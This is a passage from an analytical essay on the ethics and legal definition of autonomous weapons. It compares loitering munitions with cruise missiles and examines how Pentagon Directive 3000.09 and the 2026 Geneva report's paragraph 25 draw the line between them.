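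Michael Robillard replies in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that this picture is incoherent, because it has a machine making genuine decisions that it is not responsible for. Sparrow had anticipated this objection with the example of child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that no officer controls, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. But the example also weakens the claim that nobody is responsible, since most people would blame the adults who armed the child. Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish officers for acts they could not control, but the officers did control the decision to send the child into battle, just as an officer controls the decision to send out an unpredictable machine.

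Other philosophers doubt that the gap matters so much. Susanne Burri argues that a targeting decision is not morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon makes it. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question and ask instead whether using these weapons would redistribute the risks of war fairly, a question that applies equally to cruise missiles.

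Sparrow's remark about anti-personnel mines applies better to the loitering munition than to the Tomahawk. When soldiers lay such mines, Sparrow writes, nobody takes responsibility for the decision about "who does and does not get killed". The officer who ordered the minefield is easy to identify, but the complaint is that this officer never made a decision about the person who stepped on the mine. Tomahawk planners chose the command post as a target, but nobody chose the particular vehicle that the loitering munition finds.

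Some cruise missiles are closer to autonomous weapons. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow says that some already have a limited ability to determine which of a list of targets they will strike. If people have examined everything on the list, they have made a decision about whatever the missile hits, even though they can't predict which target that will be. The same is true in the case of the convoy and the two warheads. It would be different if the list contained only types of target.

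### Mercy and second thoughts

Leveringhaus objects that killer robots replace human agency in war. A soldier with a lawful target in the sights can still decide not to shoot, perhaps out of pity, whereas a machine attacks once it has matched a target to its program. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, similarly demanded that a human "decide afresh" each time whether to use lethal force.

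The objection that an autonomous weapon cannot relent also applies to a Tomahawk an hour into its flight. If officers come out of the targeted command post waving a white flag, the missile will still hit the building. The objection also applies to shells and, as MacIntosh points out, to bullets, so in this form it condemns nearly every weapon that soldiers throw or fire.

The objection is more plausible if it concerns the moment of launch. American officials decided against the Kandahar strike in December 1998 partly because of who else might be near that particular house. An officer launching a loitering munition does not know which crew it will attack, so the officer cannot choose to spare a particular crew and can hold back only by cancelling the whole search or narrowing it.

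MacIntosh compares the last chance to reconsider a killing to the final phone call to a governor before an execution. The comparison fits the Kandahar decision because a governor who grants a stay also spares a particular person. It fits a loitering munition poorly, because the officer who launches one chooses a kind of target without knowing which particular target it will strike.

So the remaining objection is that someone should have had the chance to spare this target. The value of that chance depends on what the person knows. People usually feel pity when they see someone, so planners who study a satellite photograph of a roof are less likely to feel it. Heller also doubts that compassion does much good in battle overall, arguing that its benefits are far smaller than the harm done by stress and anger, and that compassion itself can lead to bad outcomes.

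MacIntosh considers a subtler version, based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work on mercy. People who set out to kill may discover, when they face the act, that any death is worse than they had thought. MacIntosh accepts that people could learn this from some attacks. In those cases, users should still be able to recall the weapon, or the machine should be able to learn and call off its own attack. But people who already know the horror of killing may have nothing new to discover. People can also learn afterwards from witnesses, relatives and film, which may improve their next decision but doesn't help those they have already killed.

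Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky have recently made restraint central to the case for human control. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, they accept that machines may one day follow the laws of war as well as people do, or better, but argue that the choice not to use force would still matter. Their longer article, *Programmed to Obey* (2025), also asks how far the argument extends to other military AI. It should extend to some cruise missile planning, because if software proposes hundreds of buildings a day as targets and officers approve them without looking, nobody has really considered sparing any of them.

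### Dignity

Heyns wrote that a machine that determines whether to use force against a person may be treating that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". He added that the victims cannot appeal, even futilely, to the enemy's humanity. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a related point about due process, the right to fair treatment before a penalty. For Asaro, the essence of due process is that people can question the rules and whether they fit the case, and can appeal to human understanding.

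Nobody tells the people in the command post that a missile is coming, and they have nobody to object to. Dieter Birnbacher, another philosopher, concludes that "all of the features" that seem to make autonomous weapons an affront to dignity might be present in conventional acts of war. Heller gives examples. Bombs from a B-52 at 25,000 feet kill people who are nameless and faceless to the crew, and artillery that fires back at a gun located by radar may kill soldiers its crew knows nothing about. In "signature strikes", American drone operators attacked groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were.

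Some critics appeal instead to the victim's experience, citing evidence from Yemen that people fear being killed by a drone more than being killed directly by a soldier. But those drones had human operators and, as Heller says, people attacked from a distance cannot tell whether a person or a machine selected them.

If dignity requires a chance to appeal, or an enemy who knows the victim as an individual, the objection condemns the Tomahawk too. In the 2016 article *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow tries to distinguish autonomous weapons from widely accepted ones on different grounds, arguing that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves because they violate the respect that soldiers owe to the humanity of their enemies. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply, in a 2016 response also called *Robots and Respect*, that this distinction is "illusory".

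Sparrow's own concessions make the distinction hard to defend. Sparrow allows that a robot might be a tool an officer uses to try to kill "an indeterminate other", and that the officer's ignorance of who will die does not seem to rule out a relationship of respect. In an earlier essay, Sparrow wrote that if a bomber crew can have such a relationship with soldiers thousands of feet below, an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon might have one too.

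MacIntosh's replies mostly address whether dignity should decide the matter. Suppose Islamic State fighters are about to overrun a village whose only defence is an automatic sentry gun. MacIntosh thinks the villagers would be right to switch it on, even if death by robot is undignified. Similarly, pain is bad, but people should still grab a hot door handle to escape a fire. MacIntosh also suggests that a machine might sometimes be easier to face than a human killer who could show pity and refuses. The sentry gun and door handle examples show that other considerations can outweigh an affront to dignity, but the villagers could agree and still regret using the gun.

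One of MacIntosh's comparisons is weaker. A person dying of thirst in a desert would accept water from a drone programmed to drop it in the hottest area, so MacIntosh asks why it should matter if a machine inflicts harm instead. One answer is that people owe a justification for killing, which they seldom do for a gift. It is reasonable to care who considered that justification and whether they considered it for the particular case.

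This narrower form of the dignity objection requires that somebody has thought about the people they are about to kill. A Tomahawk strike meets that requirement only partly. The planners judged the building and, in weighing civilian harm, had to estimate who would be inside, but they may have known nothing about the cook. With the loitering munition, nobody has thought about even the specific vehicle or its surroundings before launch. The two weapons do differ, but by less than critics suggest when they contrast a machine with a human who looks at the victim.

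### Discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti base their objection on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. They argue that modern war often resembles the exercise of state power over individuals, especially when an advanced army fights an armed group in a failing state. Officials with such power must consider each case, and may not "fetter" their discretion by binding themselves in advance to a rule and refusing to depart from it.

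Lieblich (2016) gives two reasons for the duty to exercise discretion in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to governments in Geneva. Exercising discretion shows respect for the person affected, and it leads to better decisions in the long run because nobody can foresee every situation. Lieblich finds the same idea in the treaty rule that armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and thinks the rule requires discretion until somebody pulls the trigger. Until machines can reflect on their own reasoning, sending one to select targets binds human discretion in advance.

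Programming a cruise missile seems to do the same, since an early Tomahawk carried out its planners' instructions whatever happened after launch. Lieblich answers a similar challenge about bullets, rockets and artillery shells by saying that the time between firing and impact is "negligible", so circumstances are very unlikely to change. But autonomous weapons would probably operate for long periods.

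That reply works for a shell but not for a long Tomahawk flight. If time is what matters, an early Tomahawk fired to full range leaves its operator unable to change the decision for more than 20 times as long as an autonomous munition that searches for five minutes. Harpy's minimum endurance is only about one and a half times the Tomahawk's longest flight.

Lieblich also argues that simple weapons do not "presume to exercise discretion". Commanders know that a mine cannot judge, so they are likely to be careful with it, but they may be tempted to leave the judgment to a sophisticated weapon. This argument distinguishes the loitering munition from the missile. But it depends on how commanders behave, which training might change, and the long history of careless mine-laying does not support it.

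A better distinction comes from the administrative law that Lieblich relies on. In *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, which Lieblich cites, a ministry gave companies grants for new equipment but excluded items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 apiece. The judges allowed the policy because officials could have a rule as long as they remained willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say.

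A person who fires a Tomahawk has considered the particular target, while a person who launches a loitering munition has specified only a type of target. A similar distinction exists in administrative law, which forbids officials to fetter their discretion by applying a fixed rule without considering the individual case. An official who reads a company's application, refuses it and posts the letter has not done this, even if the letter takes a week to arrive and nobody can call it back. An official who has a computer refuse every application of a certain type, and never looks at one, has.

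The objection therefore holds only in a narrower form, based on respect for the particular case. The other ground, that circumstances change, applies to cruise missiles as well as autonomous weapons and becomes stronger as the delay grows. A planner who launches an early Tomahawk on a two-hour-old report may have considered the case and still decided badly.

Lieblich also argues that commanders face a dilemma. If they cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do, their judgment at launch does not cover the attack, but a weapon they can predict exactly is too simple to apply the law. This dilemma does not arise for the Tomahawk. People have already decided that its target is a military objective, so the missile does not have to apply the law, and they want it to be as simple and predictable as possible.

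Soldiers often lack the discretion that this objection demands. Orders exist partly to stop each soldier from deciding the matter again, and a gunner who loads a shell does not assess the target. But the gunner must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and someone else in the chain should have looked at the target. The duty to exercise discretion makes more sense as a duty of the whole unit than as a duty of every member at every moment.

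### Whether someone must have judged this target

The four objections lead to much the same narrower requirement, that someone must have judged the particular person or object to be a target. If nobody has, then nobody made a decision about it, had a chance to spare it or considered its case. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that some definitions of autonomous weapons include anti-radiation missiles and many self-guided munitions. The requirement does not rule out all of these, since a pilot who fires a HARM anti-radiation missile at a known radar has already judged that radar to be a target.

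Heller's examples of ordinary soldiering are the hardest test for the requirement that someone judge each individual target. When a battery shells a wood because enemy troops are probably there, nobody has judged any particular soldier or vehicle. Bomber crews in the Second World War who attacked whole districts of a city had not judged the individual buildings. If the requirement is absolute, it condemns both practices.

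| Practice | Has someone judged the particular object? | Has someone judged a limited place? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile fired at a chosen command post | Yes | Yes |
| Artillery fire on a wood where troops probably are | No | Yes |
| Mark 46 torpedo dropped on a sonar contact | Yes, if it follows that contact and not another submarine | Yes |
| Bombing of a whole city district | No | Only by treating the district as one target |
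| Harpy sent to search a region | No | No, unless someone has checked the region closely |
| Loitering munition kept for five minutes over a field that someone has just checked | No | Yes |

Critics can accept that their requirement rules out the bombing of cities. Additional Protocol I now forbids attackers to treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target, so the practice is a poor reason to relax the requirement. Critics would find it much harder to give up artillery fire on unseen positions. Soldiers under fire from a wood often cannot see who is shooting, and few critics of autonomous weapons would forbid them to shell it.

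The natural fix, and the one that fits Heller's examples, is to let people judge a small, well-understood place instead of an object. That permits the artillery fire, but it also permits a loitering munition that searches a field for five minutes after somebody has checked the field.

With that repair, the requirement no longer rules out every autonomous weapon, only sending one into a place that nobody has judged or leaving it there until the judgment is out of date. Critics who want a complete ban would have to reject the repair and explain why shelling the wood is acceptable. They could say that the munition selects its victim by matching a sensor pattern, while the shells do not classify anyone. But shelling whoever happens to be in the wood hardly shows those people more respect.

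The requirement must also be weighed against lives saved. Heller quotes Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who think autonomous weapons would act without the right reasons but accept that cutting expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override that concern. A duty to judge each target or place can be a serious moral reason and still not justify 9,000 more deaths.

### Killing as a system

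The comparison so far has looked at single weapons in flight, but Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, think the wrong lies in how killing is organised, so examining one decision or one missile may miss it. They are concerned about "intensified systematization", in which people classify enemies, calculate and try to kill as efficiently as possible until this crowds out moral restraint. They do not object to all systems, since armies need organisation and the laws of war are systematic too.

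Renic and Schwarz describe harm to both the victims and the people who kill them. They argue that fixed categories hide differences between individuals, including any that might show a person is innocent. To explain the effect on the killers, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three processes: authority relieves people of the need to judge, routine makes them concentrate on procedure, and dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to matter.

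American commanders in Vietnam measured success by the number of enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for classifying people as enemies. In the later American drone campaign, officials first justified strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, but standards fell as killing became routine. Barack Obama said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that reforms were needed to remind those involved that it was not target practice. Renic and Schwarz also discuss colonial wars and Nazi camps, but say they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide.

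These examples support the claim that systems can weaken restraint, but none involved autonomous weapons, and they show that restraint can weaken even when a person makes every decision to kill. Renic and Schwarz accept that the problem is older than the technology. They argue that autonomous weapons make it worse, because software reduces people to statistical patterns and operators tend to defer to a machine they do not fully understand. Humans often fail to exercise moral judgment, but Renic and Schwarz think these weapons are incapable of it.

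A Tomahawk also lacks that capacity. Renic and Schwarz can answer that its planners have it, and that the procedure for choosing a target leaves room for doubt. Some procedures leave more room than others. People selected the target at Minab, which was a school, during a very fast campaign in which officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence. The objection about systematic killing may apply more strongly to such a campaign than to a navy that places a few Captor mines in a strait after weeks of study.

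That makes the objection a poor way to distinguish cruise missiles from autonomous weapons, although it may be the most useful of the five for judging how armed forces use either. It also shows a weakness in the requirement that a person judge the target. An officer who approves a building for attack every few minutes has formally judged each one. But if the officer has no time to look at the evidence and expects trouble for refusing, the people inside are hardly better off than if a seeker had selected the building.

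## Where official rules draw the line

Under two official texts, a weapon can fall outside the category of autonomous weapons if people have chosen its particular target. The texts are Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, and paragraph 25 of a report that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Both were hard to draft because a plain description of a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself also fits many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades, and few governments wanted new rules to cover all of those.

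### The Pentagon's categories

The Pentagon issued the Directive in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023, and Sari still cited that revision in 2026. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* quotes the Directive's definition, under which an autonomous weapon needs no "further intervention by an operator" to select and engage targets after somebody has activated it. The 2012 version had "human operator", but Sari points out that the Directive elsewhere defines an operator as a person, so the shorter wording still leaves the judgment with a human.

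A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may track and rank those targets, time the shot and steer the weapon in, provided the operator still decides which targets to attack. Fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch missiles qualify only if crews use tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker's acquisition basket contains only operator-selected targets when the seeker switches on.

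That condition concerns the crew more than the missile, so nobody could check it by inspecting a Harpoon. It closely resembles what Scharre and Horowitz wrote about pilots who time a shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in view. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 Directive, which explains the resemblance. The policy is good evidence that the Pentagon accepted the distinction between delay and delegation, but it isn't independent evidence that the distinction is sound.

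Procedures that maximise a probability can still leave it low, and the Directive sets no figure below which the missile stops being semi-autonomous. In the earlier model of a missile flying towards a moving ship, with an average of one other ship per 500 square kilometres, the chance that the search area contains no other ship is e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average number of other ships in it. That chance is about 64% after a nine-minute flight and less than 1% after thirty minutes. A crew with a fresh report of the ship's course can narrow the search and do much better, but a crew without one could follow the best available procedures and still expect other ships in the search area.

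The category matters because senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need that review. Neither do some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle, provided the systems do not select humans as targets. This second exemption let the Pentagon keep Phalanx out of the review without classifying it as semi-autonomous.

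A fire-and-forget missile does not need the extra review, but some duties apply to both categories. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive, reproduced with annotations in Scharre (2023), also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching it on and off.

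The Directive excludes all mines, regardless of who or what selects the target. The Captor mine would therefore need no review under it, although it comes closer to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon than most missiles do.

### The exception in paragraph 25

The Geneva group worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. By 5 June 2026, the draft also had an exception for targets that people had determined themselves.

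Most of what delegates said about this exception appears in the United Nations (2026) transcripts, which software generated from sound recordings. The transcripts are unofficial and contain obvious errors, so paraphrasing them is safer than quoting them.

The draft that delegates discussed on 31 August worked in three steps:

1. A weapon qualifies if, together with its associated technology, it is able to identify, choose and attack a target while no human operator intervenes.
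2. It still qualifies if a human has designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics.
3. It does not qualify if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, that it is to engage.

Another subparagraph said that a weapon still met the description even if a particular use of it only injured people or damaged objects. The last subparagraph allowed states to revise the wording later.

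The exception in the third step matters only for weapons that meet the first step. It matters for a Harpoon, which can select a target, but not for a land-attack Tomahawk, which cannot and so would be outside paragraph 25 anyway. Brazil's delegate said the drafters wrote the exception so that the paragraph would not cover fire-and-forget weapons, which have existed for a long time.

Norway would have preferred no exception for close-in defensive guns and fire-and-forget munitions. Its delegate called the June draft a marked step back and saw no problem in covering these weapons, because they raise no particular concern about human control. Paragraph 25 only sets out what the group is examining and imposes no duties by itself. Norway still accepted the exception to reach agreement. The exception is therefore weaker evidence of a shared principle than it may seem, since some who agreed to it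 thought it unnecessary.

### One convoy or every tank

The chair opened the last week of talks by proposing to add "specific" before "group of targets". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that even then "group" could mean a class, such as tanks in general. It preferred "group of specific targets", and Switzerland, Austria, Bangladesh and others supported that wording. The chair replied that if people had to specify each member of the group, the word "group" would be superfluous and the drafters could write "specific targets".

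Pakistan saw a deeper problem because, its delegate said, officers in practice determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exception would undo the step before it, and a munition sent to search a wide area for a category of objects would fall outside the description. Pakistan asked for the record to state that characteristics alone do not make a group of targets specific.

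On the morning of 1 September, Norway offered the clearest test of what counts as a single target or a specific group, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. A single target might be an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, and a specific group might be a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Nobody has singled out each tank, but the tanks share an identity because they are together in space and time. "Enemy vehicles" are not a specific group, because being an enemy vehicle is only a trait.

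Norway also concluded that three enemy combatants whom an operator picks out by name in three different parts of the battlefield are not a group in this sense, so a weapon sent after all three would not benefit from the exception. This makes more sense if the test is what the operator knows about the surroundings, because the operator can check a whole convoy's surroundings with one look at the road but would have to check each combatant's location separately. The operator would need those checks even after identifying each combatant more precisely than any tank in the convoy.

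Time also affects Norway's test, although the test has no time limit. A convoy that is together at launch may split up at a crossroads within an hour, leaving some tanks parked among civilian lorries. The officer determined a specific group, but the weapon reaches scattered vehicles that have only their type in common.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded an understanding of the phrase. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they set only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exception does not apply.

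This resolves most of the worry about "tanks in general", but it leaves open how recently someone must have identified the formation and how sure they must be that nothing else is near it.

### The dispute over "the moment of engagement"

Those gaps caused the sharpest argument of the week. Brazil was willing to exclude fire-and-forget weapons because they operate for a short time, so their operators have a fair idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. A loitering munition might also have a specific target, but search for it for hours or days while those circumstances changed. Brazil thought such a weapon posed much the same problems as an autonomous one, and proposed that the exception apply only if personnel also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement.

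Ireland supported Brazil. In the United Nations (2026) transcript for that afternoon, its delegate called the exception a loophole and argued that an operator's judgment about a target degrades the farther and longer the weapon operates. The failures caused by stale facts support the point about time, although a limit on flight time would not have saved the school at Minab.

Later that afternoon, the chair added the words "and the moment of engagement" to the exception, to deal with systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Pakistan and Türkiye both understood this to mean that the exception would cover a weapon only if people determined its target and the moment it struck. Pakistan thought this the most important improvement in the text, but Türkiye opposed it because fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions would no longer qualify for the exception.

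Nigeria worried that the addition might exempt more weapons rather than fewer. That cannot happen if both conditions must be met, because a second condition only makes an exception harder to use. Bangladesh described the danger better, warning that an operator might claim to have determined the moment by setting a broad time window, then let the weapon choose the exact moment within it.

Several states responded by citing older weapons. Singapore's delegate said that operators cannot fix the exact moment when a missile or torpedo will strike, because its target moves. India mentioned cruise missiles, for which the target is known in advance but the exact moment of engagement may not be. The United Kingdom added mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions. China's delegate pointed out that weapons that activate passively have existed since the First World War, and said that the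 new wording would cover many weapons that are not autonomous.

Singapore's objection is the strongest of these, because a Harpoon needs the exception to stay outside the category and its crew cannot know to the second when it will hit. India's cruise missile needs the exception only if it has a seeker that can select an object. If it flies to coordinates, it is outside the category however strict the exception is.

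China's example works less well because the history, though correct, does not bear on this amendment. A weapon that waits passively for whatever comes along, as a mine does, has no specific target, so it could not have qualified for the exception even before the chair's addition. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on whether it can identify and select a target, and the words about timing do not affect that.

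Israel objected on principle. Its delegate argued that the essential question was who determines the target. If people have done so, they have already made the critical judgment, no matter when the weapon carries it out. This argument separates delay from delegation. Brazil's proposal assumed instead that a choice can stop determining the result if enough time passes. In the model of the missile and the moving ship, Israel's argument fits the nine-minute flight much better than the thirty-minute one.

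Delegates then looked for a vaguer phrase. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil, France and Norway could accept. The United States preferred "timing of the attack". Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances, since the weather may change and the enemy chooses its own actions, and proposed that personnel should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil objected that a weapon could then fall outside the category just because it had a specific target, even if its operators could not predict the conditions in which it would attack.

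Both had a point. An operator cannot determine what the sea will look like in three hours, but "take into account" is a very weak requirement. A limit on how long the weapon may search would have avoided both problems, because an operator can determine search time in advance. The 1907 mine convention set a limit of this kind by requiring unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

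Singapore and India wanted to deal with time elsewhere in the report, in the paragraphs on limits to an autonomous weapon's duration, area and scale of operation. But those paragraphs concern weapons inside the category. If a munition with a chosen target is outside it, the limits on duration do not apply, even if the munition circles all day. France answered that the laws of war still apply to everything outside the category. They do, but they contain no general limit on how long a weapon may search.

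According to the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September, the chair held back paragraph 25 when delegates began reading the revised report that day, because its wording might still change. In the explanation given on 4 September, the chair discussed who had determined the target and did not mention timing.

That evening the delegates stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks run late without formally missing the deadline. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026), an AFP story, reported that 128 countries had reached agreement by Saturday. The delegates' report, listed by UNODA (2026) as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is not a treaty. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and that, in its view, the elements as a whole create no new legal obligations.

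### Five weapons under both rules

The table applies the Directive, and paragraph 25 as the chair explained it, to five attacks. A phrase about timing or circumstances would make the exception in paragraph 25 harder to use, mainly for weapons that search for a long time.

| Attack | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25, as the chair explained it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile sent to a building | Semi-autonomous | Outside | A seeker that could select another building |
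| Anti-ship missile sent at a group of ships | Semi-autonomous, if procedures favour a basket with only those ships in it | Outside, if the crew identified that formation | Firing at any warship in the area |
| Sensor-fuzed shell fired over a tank column | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Firing at a valley that may contain tanks |
| SPICE-250 with a chosen target and a fallback | Semi-autonomous, if an operator selected both | Probably outside, if people determined both | A fallback that people define only by type |
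| Harpy sent to search a region | Autonomous | Inside | For paragraph 25, sending it at one known radar |

Both definitions clearly exclude a cruise missile fired at a chosen building from the category of autonomous weapons. This holds even if the building turns out to be a school, because neither definition depends on how good the information was. Planners at Minab would have been using a semi-autonomous weapon with a specific target, though classifying it that way does not imply approval of how people use it.

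The two rules apply different tests to the anti-ship missile. The Directive's condition depends on what the basket is likely to contain, so a crew that fires into a crowded strait without checking has at least arguably failed it. Paragraph 25's exception depends on whether people determined the group. The same crew may have had one particular formation in mind and so still satisfy the exception, however many ferries lie in the missile's path. On this point the Directive, the older American rule, is stricter, even though it sets no minimum probability.

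Sensor-fuzed shells easily fit both exceptions when someone has seen the column of tanks. CNAS (2021) describes such munitions as engaging a concentrated group selected by human operators, with each submunition then selecting its own target within the group. The cluster munitions treaty also exempts some of these shells, based on the number and weight of their submunitions, which an inspector can check in a warehouse. Inspecting a stored SMArt 155 can't establish whether a future gun crew will have seen the tanks.

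The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which could have led to a different answer. Bangladesh understood that phrase to mean that a human had determined the individual targets within the group. An officer who has watched twelve tanks on a road could perhaps claim to have done this, but one who knows only that a tank company is on the move could not. The chair kept "specific group of targets", which allowed for the ordinary use of these shells.

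The Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb is harder to classify. If its crew assigns it a particular rocket launcher and a backup in case it cannot find the first, and a person has confirmed both, then an operator has selected both targets and the bomb is semi-autonomous under the Directive. Under the chair's explanation, it is probably outside paragraph 25, because people determined both targets and the bomb only checks whether the preferred one is there.

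But if the launchers are in different valleys, they are not together in space, so on Norway's reading they are not a specific group. The crew would then be using an autonomous weapon even though a human had picked out everything it could attack. This result is hard to defend if what matters is who chose the target, but easier if what matters is whether people know where the weapon will strike.

Now suppose the fallback is any rocket launcher in the area. The bomb still has a specific target and may well hit it. If it doesn't find that target, it searches for any launcher, and it should then count as autonomous under both rules. The exception in paragraph 25 fits this attack badly, because the planners chose a specific first target but only a class of targets for the fallback. The exception is best read as covering a weapon only if people have determined everything it may attack. Otherwise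 a planner could keep any searching weapon from counting as autonomous by also giving it one specific target.

Harpy is autonomous under both rules when it searches a region, because its crew has set only a category of target. Two proposed amendments would have changed this. China wanted paragraph 25 to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people, and Russia at first asked for wording about causing death to a person. Harpy was designed to destroy radars, so China's version would have excluded the weapon that people on both sides most often cite as autonomous.

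The chair resisted definitions based on design because armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not plan. He gave the example of the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, which became an excellent anti-tank gun. In his statement on the last day, he recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function.

The rules give different answers if a crew sends a Harpy at one known radar. The Directive classifies the weapon, so a Harpy that can select radars for itself would probably still count as autonomous, whatever its crew intended. The exception in paragraph 25 depends on the attack, so this Harpy would be outside the category. Yet if the known radar switches off and another starts transmitting an hour later, the munition may dive on the second. This is close to the case that worried Brazil, and a condition about time or circumstances would have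 helped bring it into the category.

The difference also matters to people who buy weapons. Officials who apply the Directive have to classify a missile before its development, when they can ask how its future crews will be trained and can refuse to proceed. Classification under paragraph 25 depends on both what a system can do and what particular people determined before a particular attack. A lawyer reviewing a new missile can assess its capabilities at once but can only guess what its users will determine, so a cautious government would have to treat the missile as autonomous until it knew how crews would use it.

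### How wide to draw the category

Lundgren and Wood criticise broad definitions of autonomous weapons, and the drafting in Geneva shows the trouble such definitions cause. The opening words of paragraph 25 alone would cover every homing missile able to settle on one ship among several. Most states did not want that, so they needed an exception, but the exception left a gap for long searches that Brazil and Ireland then tried to close. Czechia similarly did not want the description to automatically cover defensive systems, which engage incoming threats under severe time pressure.

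Norway replied that a broad description does little harm at this stage, because states can narrow it more easily than they can widen it. This is convincing if later rules only require a degree of human control that a well-run Phalanx crew already exercises, but much less so if states want to ban everything in the category. How broad the definition should be therefore depends on what the rules will require or prohibit, which the group had not settled.

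The American delegation also appealed to older weapons in the debate on human control. Its delegate said on 1 September that existing law has permitted weapons with autonomous functions, and that people have for decades used automated controls to carry out their judgments about what the law requires. The programmed depth limit on the MU90 torpedo is one such control. The United States concluded from this history that human control should not become a separate legal standard. The history supports the more modest claim that limits people set before launch can be a real form of control. The MU90 offers little evidence about whether such limits are enough for a weapon that searches a whole region.

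The Convention's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for its Seventh Review Conference and agreed to hold more talks. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty and that the United States and Russia opposed such a mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.
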